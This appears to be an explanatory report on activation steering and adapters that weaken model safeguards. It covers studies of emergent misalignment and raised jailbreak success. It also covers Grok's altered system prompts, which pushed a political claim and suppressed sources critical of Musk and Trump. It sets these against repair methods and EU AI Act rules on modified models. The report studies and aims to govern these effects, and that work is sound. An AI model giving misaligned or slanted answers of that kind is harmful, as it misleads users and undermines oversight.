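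In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about how robust emergent misalignment is. They reproduced it in Qwen2.5 14B with a rank-1 adapter, using risky and safe answers to the same 6,000 financial questions. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and more bad training could misalign the model again. The result weakens some claims about emergent misalignment, but it also means a deployer can't count on a handful of good examples to repair a bad adapter.

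The misbehaviour also varies from question to question, so a short list of test questions can easily miss it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the original model's activations on a question could predict how well aligned its answer would be after the narrow training. This might eventually help deployers choose their test questions.

It is less clear whether a monitor could detect the problem inside the model. Earlier work found that different bad datasets produce similar directions in the activations, which a monitor could watch for. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found no such common direction in its experiments, where the misalignment seemed specific to each subject.

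### Getting the same effect from a steering vector

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, turned the effect of bad training into a steering vector. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, subtracted the original models' activations from the new ones, and added the difference to the original models while they ran. This table gives the percentage of harmful requests in one benchmark that got a harmful and coherent answer:

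| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

In every case, the steered model gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned model that the vector came from. But this may not be quite the same as emergent misalignment, which originally meant bad answers to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code typically still refused harmful requests, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on the benchmark in the table. At least part of Cao and colleagues' result looks like the loss of refusals that other steering studies have found.

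The vectors also came from models the researchers had deliberately trained on bad examples. Vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so the experiment is better evidence about choosing a vector carelessly or maliciously than about steering in general.

The share of harmful answers varied greatly with the strength of the steering. In a separate series of tests on the 27-billion-parameter model, it was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5 and 12.8% at 3. At 5 it was zero, but only because the text had become incoherent. A test at one strength is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same vector. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes.

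### The Grok incidents

A model's behaviour can also change sharply without any edit to its weights or activations. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. One user had only asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that somebody had circumvented its review process for such changes.

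In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI traced them to a software update late on 7 July that had brought old instructions back into use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One instruction, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" in the statement reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

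These are the company's own explanations. If they are right, an inspector who compared Grok's weights before and after either change, or searched for a steering vector or adapter, would have found nothing. A few sentences in a prompt did more visible damage than many steering vectors would, so the technical size of a change is no better a guide to its effects than its purpose is.

Earlier that year, in February, users found a similar problem in Grok's published system prompt, which included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). Users couldn't have found a steering vector this way unless the company had also published its configuration.

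### Steering that makes models safer

Steering can also reduce harmful output. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used it against toxic language, with only 32 toxic and 64 harmless sentences as training data. On prompts designed to draw out toxic text, Qwen2.5 7B had a toxicity score of 29.4%. A plain steering vector cut this to 14.2%, and adjusting the vector's strength for each token cut it to 9.8%. In both cases, the model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell only from 74.2% to about 73%. Lee and colleagues' conditional steering cut the toxicity score to 11.1% with no loss on the exam.

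These results are encouraging, but the main checks for side effects were the exam and how well the model predicted Wikipedia text. Siu and colleagues found that steering affected reasoning less than any other ability, so small losses on an exam don't rule out changes in refusals or in how the model treats users.

Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering on their wider set of behaviours, with mixed results. When the aim was to make models answer harmful requests, adding a condition greatly reduced the side effects without making the steering less effective. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the test questions resembled ordinary text and triggered the condition too often. Steering Llama against false statements made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, even with a condition. A condition only controls when the steering vector is applied, so the vector can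 still have these side effects whenever the condition is met.

Another approach is to repair the vector itself by removing the part that lies along the refusal direction. In the clinic example, this means subtracting from v its component along w:

v − (w · v)w = (2, −1.08, 1.44)

The repaired vector leaves the warning score at 4.4, but it lowers the second number, which tracks hedging, by only about a third as much as before, so the engineers lose part of the effect they wanted. In real models, Li and colleagues found that this repair typically reduced a vector's effect on attack success by only 15% to 25%. They think refusal probably depends on more than one direction.

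Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got much better results by letting an optimisation program search for the direction to remove. The program looks for the direction whose removal best restores refusals, while keeping the vector's intended effect and not increasing refusals of harmless requests. They tested vectors for three traits in seven scenarios, one with plain requests and six with attacks. These are the average attack success rates, in percent:

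| Model | Unsteered | Steered | After simple repair | After optimised repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering. On average, the vectors kept between 88% of their intended effect, in Qwen2.5 14B, and 113%, in Llama. Refusals of harmless but delicate requests rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered models. That balance depended on the constraints. In one test without them, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

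This is good evidence that steering doesn't have to weaken a model's safeguards. But a deployer would have to run the search for every vector, with a suitable set of harmful requests, and the search protects only the behaviours it measures. Xiong and colleagues tried the simpler method of including harmful prompts among the examples used to make the vector, which also reduced the side effects in preliminary tests.

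Whichever remedy a deployer chooses, testing it with plain requests is not enough. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that, across several steering methods, steered models could keep their safeguards on ordinary tests and still become much easier to attack. This is probably because an attack disguises a harmful request, so the activations look more like those for a harmless one. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests then makes it more likely to answer the disguised one too.

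### From small models to large ones

The steering experiments described here used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while the clinic chain's model has 70 billion. Betley and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show that emergent misalignment occurs in large commercial models, but they used fine-tuning, not steering.

Side effects do not seem to shrink as models grow. Li and colleagues' results for the Qwen2.5 family give the average change in attack success, in percentage points and in either direction, across all their vectors and strengths:

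| Model size | Plain requests | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Model size made little difference with plain requests. Under attack, the three larger models changed far more than the smallest, but the change did not increase steadily with size. Emergent misalignment shows a similar tendency. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker OpenAI models, and they cite work in which it increased with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma.

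The exact figures transfer poorly even between models of the same size. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same degree of overlap with the refusal direction had more than three times as much effect in Qwen2.5 7B as in Llama 2 7B. Siu and colleagues ranked steering methods by how much they achieved relative to their side effects, and found that the ranking stayed fairly stable across Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Tests on a small model may therefore help a deployer choose a method, but the deployer still has to measure the side effects on the model it will run.

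Outside researchers with the hardware can do this for large open-weight models, but for closed models they depend on the access the developer offers.

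## When a modified model counts as a new model in EU law

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that changes a general-purpose AI model can become the provider of the modified version, with its own legal duties. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change is significant. The main sign is that the change took more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training). On reasonable assumptions, the clinic chain's steering vector took less than a billionth of the original model's training compute.

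Almost no runtime modification can meet this test, however much it changes the model's replies. A test based on measured behaviour or one based on foreseeable harm would be more likely to cover the vector, but neither is law and both are harder to apply.

### From two recitals to one number

The Act's articles don't explain when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The closest guidance is in two recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties themselves. According to recital 97, people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". Recital 109 limits the duties that follow from a modification to the modification itself. The provider could meet them, for example, by adding information about the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation.

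Hacker and Holweg point out that the duties in recital 109 could apply to the original provider alone or to anyone who modifies the model. They prefer the wider reading, partly because the original provider often can't know about the modification, and partly because the recital mentions duties along the value chain, which would be odd if only one company had any. They also worry that, under the narrow reading, a company could fine-tune one of the most powerful models on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the risks of the result.

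The European Commission chose the wider reading, but it considers modifiers to be providers only if they significantly change the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), its capabilities or its systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. An "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the Commission seems to avoid calling the result a new model, although recital 97 uses that term. The law firm still thinks the rules apply from August 2025 to anyone who significantly changes an older model. The original provider has until August 2027 to comply.

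The threshold applies only to parties other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original provider does to the model after the main training run belongs to the life of the same model, however much compute it takes. The provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout that life, so a developer that steers its own model already has a duty to document the steering. If the clinic chain adds the same vector and stays below the threshold, the chain has no duty to document the change, and the developer isn't responsible for it.

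When a model is fine-tuned on its developer's hosted service, it may be unclear who modified it. The European Commission would decide case by case, and an important factor is who controls the weights. A customer who orders an adapter through the developer's API might not count as the modifier, whereas a deployer that trains the same adapter on downloaded weights clearly would.

A company that keeps its model in-house may still fall under the Act. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others, or that affect people's rights. Drafting replies to patients could well qualify. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies against assuming that the Act doesn't cover a model they never release.

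The rule seems not to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no later version. The Digital Omnibus, the first major revision of how the AI Act takes effect, delayed some duties, simplified others for smaller organisations and widened the restrictions on harmful uses. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a research project's summary, lists no change for those who modify models.

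The Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers only since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No case against a deployer over a modification seems to have become public.

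The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. They do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The clinic chain's numbers

Suppose the developer trained the clinic chain's 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. For many large language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

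C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text (the forward pass) and about four more to work out how the weights should change (the backward pass).

The result for this model is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

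To make the steering vector, the chain's engineers might use 100 confident and 100 hedged letters of about 100 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens in all. They need only forward passes, so the factor is 2 instead of 6. For the adapter, they might use 40,000 letters of 250 tokens each, or 10 million tokens.

| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times as much |
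| One-third threshold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | |
| Adapter | 6 × 70 billion × 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 part in 500,000 |
| Steering vector | 2 × 70 billion × 20,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1 part in 750 million |

The estimate for the adapter is slightly too high because training doesn't compute updates for the frozen weights. This makes no practical difference, since the guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30% and these modifications are below the threshold by factors of hundreds of thousands or more.

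The number of parameters is the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cancels out and the comparison depends only on the amount of text. The chain would become a provider after training the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the developer used. The formula gives about the same result for the same letters whether the chain trains a small adapter or every weight in the model.

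The Commission chose a relative threshold so that it would treat large and small models alike. Training on a given text takes more compute in a larger model, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed threshold after training on less text. An earlier draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. For the clinic's model, that would have meant training on about 7 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the relative threshold. The training for the chain's adapter would still have been roughly 700 times too small to reach it.

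### When the modifier doesn't know the original compute

Some developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it either, the European Commission replaces it with one of two fixed thresholds:

| Original model | Starting point | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | 10²³ FLOP, the usual sign that a model is general-purpose | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
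| General-purpose, with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

At 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the clinic's model is below the second starting point, so the lower fallback would apply unless the Commission had classified the model as a systemic risk for other reasons. This fallback is 63 times lower than the chain's normal threshold, so a modifier planning a large training run has good reason to find out how the original was trained. The adapter would still be about 8,000 times too small to reach even the lower threshold.

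The fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also leaves a gap. According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft of April 2025 would also have made a modifier a provider if its training pushed the combined compute over 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They welcomed this rule because it stopped companies from splitting the development of a powerful model between them. The section on modifiers in the final version has no such rule. If one developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the second company has used less than a third of the original compute. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, but neither company would be responsible on the basis of compute alone.

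### What the new provider would have to do

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties are light because the European Commission follows recital 109 and limits them to the modification. The modifier must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need only cover the data it added. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the clinic chain's vector did make the chain a provider, its technical record might take a page or two, covering the 200 letters, the layers, the strength and the test results.

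The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

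The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a finished model further by rewarding good answers, could plausibly reach it. Hacker and Holweg cite a figure that all training after the main run may have accounted for 40% of the compute used to train OpenAI's o1. An outside company that put a similar share of compute into somebody else's model would become the provider of the modified model. A steering vector seems much less likely ever to reach the threshold.

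### Whether steering is training at all

The 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP used to make the clinic's steering vector may not count as training compute. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". The clinic's engineers compared averages and added a vector to the activations without updating any parameters, so on a literal reading their training compute is zero.

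The literal reading gives odd results. If the engineers stored the same vector in a layer's bias, the patients would get the same drafts, but the engineers would have updated parameters, and the forward passes would arguably have contributed directly to the update.

The Commission would probably count training an adapter as modifying the model, even though the base weights stay frozen and only the added weights change. It treats fine-tuning as a form of modification, and technical writers normally classify adapter training as fine-tuning.

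A broader definition applies to deciding whether a model has systemic risk. Under it, providers count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the forward passes used to generate private training data, but not compute for tests that don't improve the model. A vector that made a model better at mathematics might count under this definition. The clinic's vector probably wouldn't, because it is meant to make drafts less cautious, not to make the model more capable.

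The result for the clinic chain is the same either way, since zero and 2.8 × 10¹⁵ are both far below the threshold. But a change can be a modification without being training, and the underlying question is whether it is significant. For steering, the amount of compute may not measure significance at all, so a result below the threshold may not show that the change is insignificant.

The Commission has left some doubt about whether a deployer below the compute threshold can assume it is not a provider. The guidelines treat the threshold as indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. But in its published answers to common questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's compute. A deployer would naturally read this as a firm rule, and it would be surprising if the Commission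 fined the deployer for relying on it.

### The case for counting compute

The compute test is predictable and easy to apply. A company can calculate the compute before it spends anything, without running the model or hiring a tester, and the European Commission can check the result. The Commission values this because so many companies have to work out whether they are providers. If an authority had to examine every change made by thousands of modifiers, it would have little time left for the largest developers.

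A high threshold also suits the duties it triggers. A modifier that has used a third of the original compute has probably also used a lot of new data, so a copyright policy and a public summary of that data would be informative. People would learn very little from a summary of the clinic's 200 letters. Other rules, such as liability law and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, address whether those letters made the drafts dangerous.

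The same threshold applies to both data and documentation of behaviour, so the test can't separate them, although some might find this argument stronger for data than for documentation.

 Anyone who builds on a modified model needs to know how it behaves, even if the modifier used very little new data.

The test's main weakness is that compute is a poor guide to how much a small change affects behaviour. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". In the experiments on steering vectors and rank-1 adapters, refusals and other behaviour changed greatly at a tiny fraction of the threshold. Hacker and Holweg argued for extending the duties to modifiers because a company could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech, but that company would also escape the duties if it used only a few million tokens. The Commission accepted their reading of recital 109,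 but its threshold leaves most of the gap in coverage open.

### Measuring how far the behaviour has moved

Another option is to test the original and modified models and see how much they differ. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

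The best argument for this approach is that it measures something close to what the Commission's criterion is about. The result also doesn't depend on where a change is stored, so merging an adapter or storing a steering vector as a bias would not alter it.

The first method compares capability profiles. Testers estimate the model's level in four broad cognitive domains from how difficult a task it can manage in each. They do this before and after the change and add up the differences:

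d = |C₁ − C′₁| + |C₂ − C′₂| + |C₃ − C′₃| + |C₄ − C′₄|

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clinic's base model has the levels (4.0, 3.0, 5.0, 4.0) and the steered model has (3.9, 3.0, 4.8, 4.0). The distance between them is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the chain then adds its adapter and the first level falls to 3.7, that step adds 0.2, and the final model is 0.5 from the base model. The distances add up like this as long as the steps don't push the same ability in opposite directions. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure over the largest single difference partly for this reason. It works well when deployers make several small changes, because they can't hide a large total change by splitting it up.

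The second method compares the answers to individual questions. Two models can have the same profile and still get different questions right. The study suggests a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), which Goel and others introduced in 2025. It corrects for the fact that two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the agreement that testers observe, and e is the agreement they would expect from two unrelated models that are right equally often. If the models are right with frequencies p₁ and p₂, and each question has k options, then:

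e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong option.

Imagine 100 questions based on patients' messages, with three options: call an ambulance, see a doctor this week, or wait. The base model gets 80 right and the steered model 70, and they choose the same option on 80. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.59, so:

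κ = (0.80 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.51

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. After the correction for chance, agreement on 80% of the questions gives a score of only about 0.5.

This example uses the simple version, which compares only the options the models choose. The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to every option, and Goel's group found it more informative. With the full version, however, two models score 1 only if both are completely certain of the same answers, so even an unmodified model normally scores below 1 against itself. A regulator would have to allow for this when choosing a threshold.

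### What the behavioural test would miss

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles, because general-purpose models are defined by their broad abilities and the results depend less on the choice of questions. This preference is a problem for steering, which Siu and colleagues found affected reasoning far less than social behaviour. The clinic's vector could remove warnings from the drafts while leaving the profile almost unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and therefore its risks, may change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave the details for later work.

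Comparing individual answers could catch the missing warnings, but only if someone thought to ask about urgent symptoms. A general exam might show almost no difference. Format matters too, because the clinic's model writes letters and CAPA was designed for multiple-choice questions. CAPA has an extension for open answers, but Goel's group had not tested it.

It is also unclear whether the test would apply to steering at all. The study lists steering from activations among techniques that "do not directly modify the underlying model", along with better prompts and different sampling settings. Yet its list of fine-tuning methods includes BitFit, which trains only a model's biases. Adding a constant steering vector can be the same change as altering a bias, so the two lists can classify identical models differently. The study leaves open how far system-level techniques should count, so a regulator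 could resolve the inconsistency by testing the model as the deployer runs it.

Testing would take far more work than making the vector. If a test had 10,000 questions and the model needed 500 tokens to read and answer each one, a single run would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 250 times as much compute as making the vector. A company with its own servers could still run it easily. Choosing the questions, checking the answers and repeating the work for each setting would take more effort. A chain that varies the steering strength from request to request has no single modified model to test.

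To reduce the testing needed, Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for proxies, easily measured features of a change that might predict its effect. Their candidates include the money and compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change. To test these, researchers would apply one method of modification to several models at different settings, such as storing the weights of GPT-2 and Llama 7B at 8, 6 and 4 bits each. They would then measure how much each model's behaviour profile changed and check whether any proxy predicted the amount. If a proxy proved reliable, a regulator could turn a limit on behavioural change into a limit on the proxy.

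The strength α, the obvious proxy for steering, may not work well because Cao and colleagues found that harmful answers first rose and then fell as it increased. According to the study, adding abilities to a model is also much harder than removing them. The same amount of compute can therefore have very different effects depending on its purpose, and removing caution probably takes little compute.

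Finally, the study sets no threshold for any of its measures. It describes this as a policy choice and cites a lack of data on how many modified models each possible threshold would catch. It also expresses doubt that there is any objective point at which a changed model becomes a different one. The clinic chain could therefore pay for the tests, get a distance of 0.3 or a CAPA score of 0.51, and still not know whether it was a provider.

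### Asking what could go wrong

Hacker and Holweg want to keep the compute threshold but add a second way of becoming a provider. Under their "compute and consequence scanning" test, the modifier must also assess the possible consequences of its change. If this reveals a major risk, the modifier becomes a provider even if it used very little compute. They proposed this in response to the draft guidelines of April 2025, and the Commission did not adopt it.

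The scanning comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail. They rank each failure by how serious it would be, how often it might happen and how easily somebody would notice it. For the clinic's vector, the list might include a draft that leaves out an urgent warning. The harm could be severe, the frequency is unknown, and busy staff might not notice the omission.

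This test is attractive because it concentrates effort where harm is likely. Hacker and Holweg considered treating every fine-tuning as substantial until tests proved otherwise, but thought this would overburden companies that lack the means to test. They also rejected using compute as the only criterion, since even minimal fine-tuning can have unexpected effects. A scan requires some thought and a written record, after which most companies could stop. For example, fine-tuning on well-kept industrial data would normally raise no concern, while fine-tuning on hate speech would.

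They apply the test to many kinds of change, but not to steering. Their examples point in different directions for the clinic:

- Changing a setting such as temperature is normally insubstantial, though the modifier should still scan for risks. The strength of a steering vector is also just a setting.
- A company trains a chatbot with human feedback but overlooks psychological warning signs, and the chatbot gives harmful advice. They would normally treat this company as a new provider. The clinic's missing warnings look very similar.
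- A factory's maintenance assistant retrieves outdated documents, and workers could be injured or killed. They would not make the factory a model provider, because the fault lies in the system around the model, and liability law already gives the factory a reason to be careful.

The second example seems the closest, since the clinic's vector acts inside the model and affects how it responds to people in danger. But Hacker and Holweg write that a substantial modification generally requires a change to the model's weights and biases. A vector in a configuration file changes neither, even though it has the same effect as a new bias. Hacker and Holweg make exceptions, such as for a system prompt that tells a model to produce hate speech. A lawyer could therefore argue either that the clinic's vector is a substantial modification or that it isn't.

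The test also depends on which risks count. Hacker and Holweg would treat a change as insubstantial if it reduces several kinds of risk and increases only one, as long as the reductions matter most for the intended purpose. The clinic's drafts might become clearer and easier to act on, but less likely to contain warnings. Warnings surely matter more in a service that answers patients, so the change would be substantial. That conclusion seems right, but two companies could weigh the risks differently, and each would have an interest in finding its own change minor.

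A more basic difficulty is that people can scan only for consequences they can imagine. Xiong and colleagues found that a vector for JSON formatting weakened refusals, which few engineers would have predicted. Reading a list of numbers also wouldn't reveal that training on it could make a model misaligned. Hacker and Holweg cite such surprises as a reason for scanning, but a scan without tests is most likely to fail in these cases. For training with human feedback, they typically expect test evidence as well as a scan. In difficult cases, their approach therefore brings back much of the work of measuring behaviour.

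### One vector, four answers

The results for the clinic chain's steering vector differ, and so does the work needed to reach them:

| Test | Does the vector make the chain a provider? | What the chain has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | No | One calculation |
| Capability profile | Probably not, because broad abilities hardly change | Test both versions in four domains, then wait for a regulator to set a threshold |
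| Individual answers | Possibly, if the questions cover urgent symptoms | Choose suitable questions and test both versions, again without a threshold |
| Compute and consequence scanning | Arguably yes, if the scan identifies missing warnings as a major risk | Write an analysis, and probably run some tests |

The Commission currently supports only the first answer, which is also the only one the chain could give with confidence. That answer has the least to do with the patient who was told to wait.

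The last two tests could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A scan would help the chain choose questions about urgent symptoms, and comparing the answers would show whether the vector had affected them. Questions on unrelated behaviour might catch unexpected effects that the scan had missed. A regulator would still have to decide how large a difference is too large, and smaller deployers would need help with the testing. Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler compliance options for small and medium-sized companies, which would remain liable for any harm.

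Such a combination would be excessive if its only result were a page or two of documentation, which is all that recital 109 requires for most models. It makes more sense where somebody could be injured. For many of those uses, the Act has separate rules that apply to the whole system, not just the model inside it.

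## When a change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the legal requirements) after any substantial modification. Unlike the compute threshold for general-purpose models, this rule sets no minimum size for the change, so a steering vector could trigger it. Whether it does depends largely on what the provider examined in the first assessment. The rule will have no practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

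The rule applies to AI systems, meaning complete products such as a hiring tool with its model, prompts and filters. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software and AI in robot-assisted surgery among high-risk uses.

Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, analysed the rule in June 2026 in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the analysis. CERRE notes that they bear no responsibility for the contents, but all three would probably benefit if regulators treated fewer updates as substantial.

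### What makes a modification substantial

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition in Article 3(23). A modification is substantial if it meets three conditions:

- Somebody changes the system after it has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment.
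- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The first condition depends on when the change is made. If engineers add a steering vector during development, the provider assesses the system with the vector included, but adding the same vector a month after launch changes a system that has already been assessed. A system doesn't have to be sold to come under the definition, because going into service includes a company's first use of a tool it built for itself.

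The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The word "affects" is vague, and the definition gives no threshold. Read literally, an update that made a system more accurate would affect compliance, and so would any change that left the technical documentation out of date. Almost every bug fix would then be substantial, which can't be the intention.

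The recital that explains the rule is even broader. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a new assessment is appropriate after a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The difference matters when nobody has tested the modified system, because an authority would have to show that compliance had changed under the article's wording, while a realistic possibility might be enough under the recital's.

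A steering vector is unlikely to modify a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vector changes what the system writes but doesn't change these documents, so it would normally require a new assessment only if it affected the system's compliance.

### Who becomes the provider

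Whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25(1)(b), as long as the system remains high-risk. Article 25(1)(c) applies the same rule to anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose. In CERRE's example, a company connects a general chat system to software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of the new purpose, even though it hasn't altered the chat system itself.

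The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Under the July 2026 amendment, included in the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption suits a general chatbot, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a hiring tool that was high-risk from the start.

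Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it, such as a model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the rule would require the developer of an open-weight general-purpose model to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, including companies the developer doesn't know about.

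The new assessment may not require an outside inspector. Under Article 43, as given on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider of a hiring tool carries out its own assessment. Stricter procedures can apply to biometric systems and to products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The duty to reassess applies even if the modified system is used only within the company that already uses it.

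### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that continues to learn after its release from a new assessment, if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The recital describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A steering vector that an engineer chooses and switches on doesn't fit that description. Conditional steering reacts to each text automatically, but it follows a fixed rule and doesn't learn.

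Providers of other systems can probably still plan changes, because the definition of substantial modification excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns. A provider could therefore describe a steering vector, set a range of strengths, test the system across that range and record the results. Adjusting the strength within that range later would be a planned change. The US medical device regulator authorises such plans before a product is sold.

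The tests would have to cover closely spaced strengths across the range. Harmful answers can peak at an intermediate strength, as they did in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so a provider that tested only the ends of the range could miss the worst result.

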